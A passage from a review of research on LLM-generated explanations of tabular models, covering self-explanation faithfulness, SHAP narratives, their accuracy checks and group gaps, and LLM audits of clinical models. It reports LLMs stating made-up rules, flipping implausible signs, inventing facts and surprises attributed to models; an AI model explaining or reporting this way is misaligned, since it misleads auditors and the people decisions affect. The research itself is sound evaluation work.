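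In six of the 20 tasks, both the predictions and the stated rule matched the true pattern. In four, the predictions largely matched but the rule did not. In the other ten, neither matched. The explanations therefore failed to match the data in 14 tasks, but an explanation could still be faithful if Opus described a wrong rule and followed it. The clearest evidence of unfaithfulness comes from the four tasks where good predictions accompanied a wrong rule.

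The paper's other results suggest why this happened. On the two-coordinate tasks, a method that copies the label of the nearest example agreed with Opus on 91.0% of grid points. If Opus worked in a similar way, it had no short rule to report, and asking for one may have led it to make one up.

In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) compared the effects LLMs stated for each feature with SHAP values. They used four small open-weight LLMs and three financial tasks: predicting company bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of professional licences. For each numeric feature, they asked the LLM whether the feature's impact would be positive, neutral or negative. They then computed SHAP values for the LLM's predictions and correlated them with the feature's values. A correlation above 0.1 counted as positive, one below −0.1 as negative, and anything between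 as neutral.

Average agreement ranged from 25.0% to 57.2%, while random answers would agree about a third of the time. Also asking for a short reason raised the average for every LLM, but only by 1.6 to 8.3 percentage points. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the LLMs' answers reflected words such as "cash" and "profit" in the feature names rather than how the LLMs used the features.

The wording of the question may have lowered the scores. The question was about a feature's impact on the task in general and included no case or prediction, so an LLM could reasonably have described companies rather than its own predictions. "Positive" was also ambiguous. An LLM might call profit positive because profit is good for a company, but the study would count that as a claim that profit makes bankruptcy more likely. The LLMs also performed poorly on the tasks. Given one company that went bankrupt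 and one that did not, the best LLM assigned the higher risk to the bankrupt one only 64% of the time.

Li, Xu and Li (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations*, a test suite known as STaDS, asked nine LLMs to rank the features of 15 datasets by importance. To measure what each LLM relied on, they removed one column at a time and recorded the loss in performance:

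$$\Delta_j = \text{performance with all columns} - \text{performance without column } j$$

They then compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{m}(r_i - s_i)^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

where *m* is the number of features, and *r*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ are the positions of feature *i* in the stated and measured rankings. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

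On Adult, the correlations ranged from −0.54 for Mistral-7B to 0.55 for Gemma 4B, and none was significant at the 5% level. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.25 and GPT-4.1-mini −0.02. For three of the four LLMs with a full comparison on Adult, the stated ranking was closer to the correlations in the data than to the LLM's measured reliance. The gap was larger for GPT-4.1-mini on the diabetes data, where its ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the patterns in the data and −0.10 with its measured reliance. An auditor could easily mistake such a ranking for a description of the model, because it would look right to anyone who knew the data.

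Removing columns is only a rough measure of reliance, though, especially on Adult, where columns overlap. An LLM that relies heavily on marriage may perform almost as well without the marital-status column. Performance can also stay the same when many predictions change. If 20 answers go from right to wrong and 20 others go from wrong to right, the measured reliance is zero. For GPT-4.1-mini, the losses on Adult differed so little between columns (standard deviation 0.01) that their order may be mostly noise. Li and colleagues also asked what was important for predicting the label, which is not quite the same as asking what the LLM had used.

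### How all these results can be true

An explanation that names the one or two most important features can help even if the LLM can't rank the others. Suppose an LLM relies mainly on occupation and education when it classifies people in Adult, ranks those two features correctly and puts the other twelve in random order. The average rank correlation would be about 0.37. A correlation across 14 features must reach about 0.54 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test by Li and colleagues would usually find no significant agreement. But a predictor who learned about occupation and education could still make better guesses about how the LLM classifies similar people, which Mayne and colleagues would record as a positive gain.

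The models and questions also differed. AlMarri and colleagues used LLMs with 3 to 9 billion parameters and asked about features in general. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, predictors used an explanation of one case to guess the answer to a similar one. Explanations helped less as the cases became less alike, so success on similar cases doesn't show that an LLM can describe its behavior across a whole table.

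The most important difference may be the source of the LLM's predictions. In the income task, the LLM had no labelled examples, but the description contained familiar words such as "clerical" and "Masters". It could base both its prediction and its explanation on the same beliefs about who earns well. The two would then often agree even without introspection, and other LLMs with similar beliefs could write nearly as good an explanation. In the spiral and checkerboard tasks, by contrast, Opus had to find the pattern in 60 points and could not take a ready-made reason from general knowledge.

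If this is right, self-explanations are most reliable when an LLM relies on common beliefs and least reliable when it has learned a pattern specific to the table, such as a customer number that happens to predict default. An auditor looking for spurious reasons would need them most when the LLM has learned such a pattern. No study described here tests this directly. A good start would be to repeat the test by Mayne and colleagues with neutral column names and labelled examples in the prompt, so that the LLM has to learn the pattern from the table before explaining it.

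## Narratives written from feature attributions

An auditor who can't rely on an LLM's account of its own predictions can have an ordinary model make the predictions, use software to calculate how much each feature contributed, and use the LLM only to put the results into words. If a loan model relies on customer numbers, that column should appear in the text, even though common beliefs about loans give no reason to mention it.

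A narrative written from feature attributions can be wrong because the attributions don't accurately reflect the model or because the text misreports them. Most checks of narratives cover only errors in the text.

### From a prediction to a story

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, by Wannes Van den Bulck, Sofie Goethals and David Martens, gives a typical example. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, gave a German bank customer a 70% probability of being a bad credit risk, above the 25% threshold for refusing a loan. Software calculated the SHAP values and ranked them by absolute value. The three largest were for the length of the loan, the balance of the checking account and the customer's credit history.

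These three values went into a prompt with a description of the data, an explanation of SHAP values, and the predicted probability. The prompt also included the customer's whole record, next to averages or distributions for accepted applicants. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to explain the decision to the customer in at most 250 words without quoting any SHAP values. It wrote that the 48-month loan was the main reason for the refusal, that the low balance also counted against the customer, and that the credit history helped slightly.

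The LLM needs the record because a SHAP value doesn't show whether 48 months is long for a loan. But the LLM can also use the record to give reasons that the SHAP values don't support.

David Martens and colleagues introduced these narratives, which they called SHAPstories, in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4 a table of features with their SHAP values and asked for a plausible, fluent story about why the model could have made its prediction. In one story, about someone the model refused a loan, GPT-4 wrote that the applicant lived in "their own house", although the table in the prompt listed the applicant as renting.

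*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) lets users choose the style of the narratives. A user writes about five samples, and GPT-4o imitates them when it writes new narratives. GPT-4o then grades each new narrative using a separate prompt, so that the software can replace a bad one with an ordinary chart of the SHAP values.

An older approach used no attribution software. In *In-Context Explainers*, Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4 how a model's output changed across 16 slightly altered versions of a case and asked which features mattered most. They replaced the feature names with letters so that GPT-4 couldn't rely on common beliefs about income or credit. Its answers were about as faithful as those of several standard attribution methods. For logistic regression, they matched the model's coefficients better than SHAP values did. That comparison was unfair to SHAP, because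 a SHAP value also depends on how far a person's value for the feature is from the average, so a feature with a large coefficient can correctly receive a small SHAP value.

### How the numbers can misrepresent the model

To calculate a Shapley value, software needs the model's expected output given only some of a person's features. It commonly fills in the missing values in one of two ways. The interventional method draws them from the whole table, as if they were unrelated to the known values. The conditional method draws them only from people who share the known values.

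The choice matters when a model ignores a feature that is correlated with one it uses. In the earlier invented table of 200 people, 80 of the 100 older people were married, as were 20 of the 100 younger people. Suppose a model uses only age, with log-odds of −0.4 for older people and −2.2 for younger people. For an older married person, the two methods give these expected outputs:

| What is known | Interventional | Conditional |
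|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.30 | −1.30 |
| Married | −1.30 | −0.76 |
| Older | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Both | −0.40 | −0.40 |

The methods differ only in the second row. Under the interventional method, learning that the person is married does not change the expected output, because the model ignores marital status. Under the conditional method, it raises the probability that the person is older from 50% to 80%, so the expected output is 0.8 × (−0.4) + 0.2 × (−2.2) = −0.76.

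Averaging over the two possible orders, the interventional method attributes 0 to marital status and 0.90 to age. With the conditional method, marital status adds 0.54 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its attribution is 0.27 and age's is 0.63. Both pairs sum to 0.90, but an LLM given the conditional values would probably write that being married helped this person. That would be false, because the model would give the same output if the person were single.

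Interventional values are therefore better for finding out which columns a model uses. Conditional values can help an auditor look for proxies, since they show which columns carry information about the score. However, the interventional method creates impossible people, such as an unmarried husband. Such cases don't appear in the training data, so the model's output for them may be arbitrary.

Correlated columns can also share credit when the model does use them. Suppose a table contains only men, half of them are married, and the relationship column lists every married man as a husband. One model adds 2 to the log-odds for "married" and ignores "husband". Another adds 1 for each. The two models make identical predictions for every man in the table. For a married man, the interventional method attributes 1.0 to "married" in the first model and 0.5 to each column in the second. The conditional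 method attributes 0.5 to each column in both models, because it depends only on their predictions for combinations of values that occur in the table.

If education has an attribution of 0.8, it ranks second in the first model's interventional list and first in the second model's. A narrative about the second model would then present education as the most important reason, although the two marriage columns together contribute more. An auditor can avoid this mistake by summing the attributions of overlapping columns before ranking. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, point out that even small changes, such as grouping a numeric column into bands, can drastically alter attributions.

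Chakraborty, Peng and Menzies (2020), in *Making Fair ML Software using Trustworthy Explanation*, give an example from the Adult dataset in which SHAP seems to miss discrimination. A logistic regression predicted a low income for a 42-year-old divorced Black woman who did clerical work. When they changed her record to that of a white man, the model predicted a high income, and they concluded that it had treated her unfairly. In the SHAP explanation, marital status was the feature that pushed the prediction towards a low income. The explanation also included sex, but not race.

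The example doesn't prove that the SHAP values were wrong. Suppose her score was 0.3 below the threshold and being divorced had an attribution of −1.0. Changing her sex and race might add only 0.4, which would reverse the prediction even though marital status had the larger attribution. The researchers also changed sex and race together, so the test can't separate their effects. As further evidence, they listed five similar people in the training data who had high incomes, but all five also differed from her in marital status and occupation. Still, a narrative based on this explanation would probably open with her divorce and not mention race. A counterfactual test of each protected attribute would be more informative.

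Explanations can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured how often the predictions of explanation methods agreed with those of the model being explained. One method was LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a classifier's behavior around a single case. LIME's rate of agreement differed between men and women by 20.6 percentage points for a neural network trained on Adult, and by 2.4 points for logistic regression.

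SHAP had no such gap between groups when it used all the features. This is only weak evidence that it explains the model equally well for each group, because SHAP values add up to the model's output by construction, whether or not each value describes the model sensibly. Balagopalan and colleagues did find gaps when they gave SHAP only a subset of the features. They did not test narratives, but a narrative that mentions three features out of twenty also leaves out part of the explanation, and may leave out more of what mattered for one group than for another.

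All of this assumes that the developer is honest. A developer can build a model whose attributions hide the features it uses, so a model may still use protected attributes when the list omits them.

### Checking the text against the numbers

The match between a narrative and its SHAP values is easier to check. In *How good is my story?*, Timour Ichmoukhamedov, James Hinns and David Martens had a second LLM read each narrative without seeing the SHAP table. For every feature in the text, this LLM recorded the rank, the sign (whether the feature raised or lowered the score) and the value. Software then compared these records with the table and calculated three scores in the same way:

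$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of correct items}}{\text{number of features} - \text{number of missing items}}$$

If a narrative discusses four features, gives values for three of them and gets two right, its value accuracy is 2/3. Small mistakes can lower rank accuracy a lot. For example, swapping the first two of four features makes both ranks wrong and lowers the score to 2/4.

The check flagged all 60 narratives that GPT-4o wrote from deliberately shuffled SHAP values and wrongly flagged only 1 of 53 correct narratives written by people. On ordinary SHAP tables, GPT-4o's sign accuracy was about 98%, compared with 97% for the human writers.

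Prompting a model to match a user's preferred style can make its narratives less accurate. In *Explingo*, the grader gave GPT-4o's narratives full marks for accuracy and completeness when the prompt contained no samples, but they were long and did not match the style the user wanted. Adding five handwritten samples improved the style, but the share of narratives rated accurate fell to 78%. The best compromise was one handwritten sample and three generated ones that the grader had already approved, which brought the share back up to 95%.

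Grader errors may explain some of that decline. The grader had matched human labels on 96% of 50 test narratives, but it rated every narrative about suspicious PDF files written in one style as inaccurate. Zytek and colleagues suspect that phrases such as "the larger file size" were the cause, since the grader's prompt had no information about typical sizes and it could not verify them.

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens found a more serious problem for audits when they reversed the signs in the SHAP tables. A table might now show, for example, that scoring more goals made a football team less likely to have the man of the match. An LLM that followed the table would almost never give the original sign, but the narratives gave it in 15 to 31% of cases, depending on the LLM, apparently because the LLMs changed implausible signs back to plausible ones. In a dataset of school pupils, this happened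 most often with the number of classes a pupil had failed, where a positive effect is especially hard to explain.

These errors were artificial, but an LLM that receives only the table can't distinguish a corrupted sign from a strange pattern that the model has learned. Correcting the sign could therefore hide a real fault, even though it may look helpful. If a lender's model favored people with more missed payments, an auditor would urgently need to know, but a narrative that reversed the sign would describe a sensible model.

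The three scores also leave out the general claims that an LLM adds, such as that aggressive play is unpopular in football. *How good is my story?* tried to assess these claims with perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a language model finds a text. For a text of *N* tokens (words or parts of words), it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)^{-1/N}$$

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gives to token *i* after the ones before it. "Exercise is unhealthy" had almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". When the researchers rewrote 47 claims to make them less reasonable, perplexity rose for 42. But it did not consistently rise for the narratives based on reversed signs, probably because the LLMs had found plausible-sounding reasons for the false numbers. Perplexity measures how unusual a statement is, so it would also penalize a true but surprising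 explanation.

### Differences between groups

An LLM's errors can affect some groups more than others even if it has no information about who belongs to them. Van den Bulck and colleagues studied this with data on German loans, employees in Saudi Arabia, Portuguese secondary-school students and American law students. They trained a random forest on each dataset, leaving out protected attributes such as sex, age and race. From each dataset, they selected 100 people whose predictions led to an unfavorable decision, such as a refused loan or compulsory remedial classes.

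Five LLMs wrote narratives for these people under three conditions. The prompt either disclosed their protected attributes, withheld them, or disclosed them with one changed (for example, a girl became a boy). It also stated that the model had not used these attributes. Changing a disclosed attribute shows whether it affects the narrative. If two groups get different narratives when the attributes are withheld, the cause must be in their other features.

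With the true attributes disclosed, the LLMs matched the SHAP values and records as follows:

| LLM | Values correct | Signs correct | Ranks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

In 86% of the sign errors, the narrative presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavorable decision. Many of these features looked bad but improved the score. In the German data, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favor, as did a credit history labelled "critical". GPT-4o-mini never described such values correctly, while Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so 80 to 94% of the time. No one had tampered with these SHAP values, so LLMs also "correct" odd reasons that a model really does use.

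After adjusting for the large number of comparisons, the researchers found 59 significant differences between groups or conditions. Of these, 19 were in the accuracy of the narratives, 34 in the features they mentioned and 6 in their tone.

None of the 19 differences in accuracy involved Sonnet or GPT-4.1. Many of those in the smaller models came from expectations about particular values. In the Saudi data, one to five years of work experience always helped the employee, but GPT-4o-mini described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases. About 53% of the women had this much experience, compared with 26% of the men. As a result, the narratives gave the most important feature the right sign for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. There was a similar gap between younger and older employees. Changing the younger employees' age label barely affected the accuracy of their narratives (34%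 before, 32% after), so the lower accuracy came from their experience rather than their age.

Other errors occurred when the top features did not explain the decision. For a third of the Portuguese students, all three lowered the predicted risk of failure. Ministral and Mistral Large described some of these strengths as weaknesses, for example by telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". This situation is probably less common in practice, because the researchers had set the threshold for remedial classes at a 10% predicted risk of failure to get enough cases. A student could therefore exceed it despite a good record. An accurate narrative would have explained that the threshold was low.

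GPT-4o-mini also sometimes invented facts. It told Saudi employees who had received job offers from other companies that they had few such offers. This error occurred in 20 of 38 cases when the prompt withheld protected attributes, but in 6 when the prompt disclosed them.

The differences in content and tone, by contrast, came mostly from the protected attributes themselves. When the prompt disclosed race, Sonnet told 38% of the non-white law school applicants that their race and gender had played no role, compared with 12% of the white applicants. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, their share fell to 10%. The disclaimer was true, but it used up part of the 250 words. Narratives for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the features outside the top three, compared with 28.0% when the prompt withheld race.

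The tone of the narratives also depended on gender labels. The researchers counted positive and negative words and scored each narrative from −1 to 1. GPT-4.1's narratives averaged 0.44 for girls and 0.37 for boys, and relabelling the girls as boys lowered their average to 0.36. It is unclear whether a reader would notice such a small change, and the word list came from research on product reviews.

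Only Sonnet and GPT-4.1, with protected attributes withheld, showed no significant differences between groups. With 100 people per dataset and a single prompt template, the study could easily have missed smaller differences. Still, it shows why an auditor should check narratives separately from the model and not rely on average accuracy alone. A legal right to an explanation, such as the one in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, does not guarantee that different groups get equally accurate explanations.

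### How causal claims enter a narrative

A narrative can pass all three accuracy checks and still make claims that the SHAP values do not support. *Explingo* describes the same facts about a house in two styles. In the first, the small living space "reduces its predicted price" by about $12,000, which describes the model's output. The second style, "This house is cheaper because it has less above ground living space", makes a claim about the housing market. Narratives in the second style had a perfect average accuracy score, slightly higher than those in the first. The grader compared only features, values and signs, and did not check whether a narrative was about the model or the market.

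This rewording hardly matters for houses, since larger houses usually cost more. But if a man's marital status has a SHAP value of +1.2, it changes "being married raised his predicted income" to "he earns more because he is married", which is a claim about marriage that SHAP values cannot support.

Prompts often ask for causal wording. *How good is my story?* instructed the LLMs to suggest why each feature could have contributed, and Van den Bulck and colleagues treat cause-and-effect relationships as part of what makes a text a narrative. When an LLM has to say why a short work history lowers a score, it will usually offer a reason about workers, because the prompt has no information about why the scoring model learned that pattern.

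Some causal claims concern features with no SHAP value. The random forest for the Portuguese students did not use their health, and the prompt stated this. But when the prompt disclosed that a student was in poor health, GPT-4o-mini mentioned health in 27.9% of narratives, compared with 1.8% for students in good health. Nearly half of these mentions blamed health for the outcome. One student read that very bad health could "significantly affect your ability to focus and perform well in school", which may be true of students in general but played no part in this decision. Changing good health to bad in the prompt raised the share of narratives that mentioned health from 2% to 44%.

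Advice can also introduce unsupported claims into a narrative. The narrative for the German bank customer ended by recommending a smaller loan with a term closer to 18 months, and described the shorter term as the most effective step. No one had run the model with a shorter term to see whether the decision would change. The loan amount was not among the top three features, so the LLM didn't have its SHAP value. Its input showed only that the customer wanted to borrow nearly twice the average for accepted applicants. Yet the narrative scored 100% for values, signs and ranks.

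A developer could prevent much of this by limiting the LLM to statements about the predicted score and testing any recommended change on the model before showing it to a customer. An auditor could then check every sentence, though the text would be duller.

### Whether narratives help their readers

Readers generally like narratives. In the SHAPstories surveys, data scientists found them convincing 77.8% of the time, though less often than members of the public did. The data scientists saw them mainly as a way to communicate with others. Only 38.9% said that narratives made them more confident in their own understanding, but 91.7% expected this benefit for a general audience. Five objected that the stories made assumptions that were not necessarily correct, which one described as "postulating beyond the facts".

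Narratives also improved understanding in a separate test with 68 people, who answered questions about credit decisions using either a story or a chart of SHAP values:

| Task | Correct with story | Correct with chart |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Predict the effect of changing two features | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% |

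The first two differences were statistically significant. The first was partly due to format, because a written summary is easier to match to a written story than to a chart. The second is better evidence, since readers had to work out something about the model. When participants made the credit decision themselves, they agreed with the model 44.1% of the time with either format. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reviews this work and also concludes that the stories improved understanding but did not affect whether people agreed with the model.

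In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether narratives help with practical tasks. An XGBoost model forecast a French household's weekly electricity use. For each of 60 weeks, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote a narrative from the SHAP values. The same two LLMs, in place of human readers, then made 2,730 judgments across five experiments. In the main comparisons, they had the same numerical information with and without the narrative.

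| Task for the judge | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the forecast's error was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Predict how the forecast would change with new inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognize a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Flag an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% |

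In the third task, the narratives accompanied only the five earlier weeks. None of the differences in the first four rows was statistically significant, though the study was too small to rule out moderate benefits.

To create unreliable forecasts, Lukassen and colleagues fed the model a false record of earlier electricity use that did not fit the season, with low figures in winter and high ones in summer. The LLMs then wrote narratives that matched the new SHAP values but made the unreliable forecasts sound reasonable. The judges rarely noticed the problem even without a narrative, and with one they noticed it half as often.

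In the remaining experiment, some judges received a narrative written for a different week. Their accuracy was 45.8%, compared with 47.9% for judges with the right narrative and 45.0% for those with none. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.90 with the wrong narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.81 with none. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of text raises confidence. The evidence for this is weak, because the increase with the wrong narrative narrowly missed statistical significance. In the first experiment, adding a narrative to the SHAP values and performance figures did not significantly raise confidence either.

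These results are consistent with the SHAPstories surveys, in which people who struggled to read a chart understood more when given a story instead. The LLM judges could already read the SHAP values, so the narrative mostly repeated information they had. An auditor who is comfortable with attributions may likewise gain little from a narrative.

It is harder to tell whether narratives also make people worse at noticing a bad prediction. LLM judges are only a rough guide to human readers, and forecasting one household's electricity use is very different from auditing loans. Karolczak and Stefanowski cite two related studies with human participants. In one, people who could see a model's feature weights were worse at detecting its errors than people who could not. In the other, feature attributions led people to accept wrong predictions. Neither study used narratives, which are likely to be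 more persuasive than a list of weights.

Lukassen and colleagues suggest checking separately whether a case is unlike the training data and showing any warning before the narrative. They have not tested whether readers would heed the warning.

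## Models read or queried by an LLM

To write an audit report, an LLM can read or query another model instead of restating its attributions. People found faults by reading models long before LLMs could help, and the best-known case involves a pneumonia model.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, an American project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate method produced rules that people could read, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying.

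The asthma case that Qu and colleagues mention comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Caruana, Lou and colleagues trace the pattern to the hospitals' practice of sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment cut their risk below that of other patients.

The project's researchers knew several ways to remove this pattern from a neural network, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If hospitals also treated pregnant women with pneumonia more intensively, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, which had learned the same pattern about asthma but represented it in a single weight that they could change.

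Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. It predicted deaths slightly better than a random forest, and its curve for asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did its curves for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect a similar cause, since these patients may also get earlier or more intensive care. An expert who agrees can delete or redraw these curves without changing the rest of the model.

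The curves also showed how people had recorded the data. The recorded heart rate was zero for 91% of patients, and no patient had a value between 40 and 120. Apparently someone had entered every normal heart rate as zero.

Finding all this took people who knew medicine and had time to study every curve. Another model in the same paper, one that predicted hospital readmissions, had more than 4,000 terms.

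### From curves to a list of surprises

Eight years later, Rich Caruana was part of a team that gave this job to an LLM. The team's paper, *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues, 2023), introduced TalkToEBM, which works with explainable boosting machines, the additive models described in *InterpretML* (2019). These models build their curves from many small decision trees, so each curve stays flat over one range of values and then jumps to the next level, a shape that text can describe exactly.

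The software writes out each curve as a list of intervals and values. In the pneumonia model, the age curve starts at −0.467 for ages 18 to 50.5 and ends at 0.503 for ages 88.5 to 106, with an upper and a lower bound for each value. GPT-4 received one curve at a time, with a description of the task and an instruction to watch for anything abnormal. It described the curve's general pattern, answered questions about it and condensed its answers to a few sentences. GPT-4 then received the summaries for all the features in a final prompt and produced a ranked list of surprises. Sending the curves separately also kept each input within GPT-4's length limit at the time. The whole model came to 43,592 tokens, which was over the limit, but no single curve needed more than 2,345.

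GPT-4 read the curves fairly well. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) tested it on 31 curves from six datasets. It correctly identified the largest jump in 27 of them, compared with 9 for GPT-3.5, and read 64 of 75 values correctly. These results are now of historical interest.

An LLM can read a value correctly and still misinterpret it. When Lengerich and colleagues asked for the average risk of an 82-year-old patient, GPT-4 correctly read 0.29 from the age curve, converted it to a probability and answered 57.2%. They count this answer as correct, but 0.29 is only what age adds to the log-odds, and the model's starting point is far below zero because only about 11% of the patients died. Adding 0.29 to the log-odds of an 11% risk gives a risk of about 14%.

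Some of the surprises GPT-4 listed were useful and others were wrong. For albumin, a protein in the blood, it flagged negative values on the curve, which are impossible and might be data errors. It also listed as surprising that the predicted risk rose as albumin increased to about 2.1 grams per decilitre, since low albumin usually means poor health. But the dataset recorded missing albumin values as 0.0, so much of that rise was a difference in risk between patients without a measurement and patients with one. Doctors may order such tests less often for people who look well, which is how Caruana and colleagues explain a similar pattern in another blood test. GPT-4 did not mention missing values. Lengerich and colleagues add that its wording was ambiguous, because it could also have meant a jump at 1.5 or the gradual rise after that, and each would need a different explanation.

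GPT-4 also listed the drop in risk with rising systolic blood pressure as a surprise, because high blood pressure is usually dangerous. But in acutely ill people, very low blood pressure is a warning sign, and Lengerich and colleagues call its link to hospital deaths well known. GPT-4 had apparently compared the curve with general health advice.

Neither of the two published lists of surprises mentions asthma. Both cover only numeric measurements, so GPT-4 may never have received the asthma curve. The lists therefore provide no evidence that the method would have caught the asthma fault, the most famous one in these data.

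### Surprises without a model

Lengerich and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for surprises in a pneumonia model without giving them the model. GPT-3.5 listed five, including that current smokers were less likely to die than other patients. It attributed all five to the model and rated each between 3 and 5 out of 5 for how surprising it was. GPT-4 replied that it could not see any graphs and gave only hypothetical examples.

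Three of the surprises that GPT-3.5 invented concerned length of stay, season and smoking, which are not among the 46 features that Caruana and colleagues list. An auditor could catch these by comparing column names. The other two concerned age and blood pressure, which are in the data, so an auditor would have to look at the curves to catch those.

GPT-4 could also describe a curve correctly when it contradicted background knowledge. Bordt and colleagues swapped the values for men and women in a model of survival on the Titanic. GPT-4 wrote that being male improved a passenger's chances and called this counterintuitive. That is better than changing an implausible sign back to a plausible one, as several LLMs did when writing narratives, or relying on scrambled column names. But the researchers tested only two models this way and describe their evidence as far from conclusive.

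None of this work measured how many real faults GPT-4 missed or how many of the surprises it flagged were faults. Measuring either requires knowing the faults in advance.

### An audit with known flaws

Many models are not additive, and a vendor may let customers see only the predictions. An LLM auditing such a model has to choose which cases to send it. Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, asked GPT-4o to work out hidden rules, such as a program that turns a list of numbers into one number. With random examples, GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten. It did better when it chose its own queries, and less well when it was given the results of such queries without having chosen them. Part of the benefit therefore came from testing its own guesses.

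Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested a much newer LLM on realistic models. They used public data from the International Stroke Trial, which cover 19,435 patients in 36 countries. The models used 25 facts recorded when each patient joined, such as age, drowsiness and blood pressure, to predict two outcomes at six months: death, and death or dependency on others. For each outcome, Liu and Yang trained a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network, which gave eight clean models. They trained on the 11,749 patients who joined by March 1995 and kept the 7,686 who joined later for testing.

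They then made three flawed copies of each model by adding a term to its log-odds:

| Flaw | Term added to the log-odds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Underpredicted subgroup | −1.0 for patients who meet two or three conditions | Women with a severe type of stroke |
| Reversed direction | Minus twice the effect of an established risk factor | Drowsiness lowers the predicted risk |
| Implausible step | +1.0 or −1.0 above a cut point | Predicted risk jumps above age 69 |

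For a reversal, the added term is

$$\delta(x) = -2\,\bigl(f(x) - f(x_{\text{ref}})\bigr)$$

where *f* is the clean model and *x*_ref is the same patient with the risk factor set to a reference value, such as "not drowsy". If drowsiness adds 0.8 to a patient's log-odds in the clean model, the flaw subtracts 1.6, so drowsiness now lowers them by 0.8.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, in separate sessions. The prompt did not mention planted flaws. Astra could write code to get the model's log-odds for any case it invented, but it had no access to patient records or the model's internals. Liu and Yang fixed the judging rules before the first run and had a program apply them. They also checked the logs and found that Astra had not tried to get around the access limits. A typical audit took 16 minutes.

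### What Astra found

Each audit had to produce a surrogate, a simpler formula that imitates the model. Astra could combine linear terms, products of two features, and hinges, which are zero up to some value and change linearly after it. On the later patients, its surrogates reproduced the models' log-odds with an average R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for an additive formula that Liu and Yang fitted themselves, as an analyst might. Astra's surrogates were less accurate than that formula for only 4 of the 32 models.

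Astra achieved this with detailed surrogates, which had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 in the analyst's. Few doctors would read a formula that long, though a program can check it.

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. To be credited with finding a subgroup, it had to report a group that overlapped substantially with the true one and a shift of at least half the true size. For a reversal, it had to name the risk factor. For a step, it had to give the feature, the sign and roughly the right cut point. Its three runs on each model always agreed, so the result is effectively 23 of 24 flaws found, with a 95% interval of 80% to 99%. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, Astra listed the planted flaw first.

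Liu and Yang also wrote a script for the same task. It found all 24 flaws, and none of its 45 reports failed their check. The comparison favors the script, because Liu and Yang knew the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors, while Astra had to supply the medical knowledge and design the search itself. The script's reports were also almost certain to pass, since it used the same measures as the check. Still, an auditor who knows exactly what to look for may not need an LLM.

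### Problems that failed the check

Astra reported 1,132 problems, far more than the number of planted flaws. Liu and Yang used a program to test the 1,089 that could be checked against the audited model's average behavior. A reported step or subgroup passed if its effect was at least 0.25 in the reported direction, and a reported wrong direction passed if the risk factor lowered the predicted risk on average. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% of these reports to fail, but 655 (60%) did.

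They later sorted the failures:

| Kind of problem | Checked | Passed | Real but small | True for some patients | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Wrong direction | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroup | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

"Real but small" means the effect was present on average and at least half as large as Astra had reported, but below 0.25. Nearly all of these effects were steps in the boosting machines and boosted trees, which are made of steps. Their median size was 0.15, which would raise a 20% risk to about 22.5%, and some were under 0.05. Liu and Yang chose these categories after seeing the results and set no minimum size, so the 412 reports are evidence that Astra described something in the models, but not that it needs fixing.

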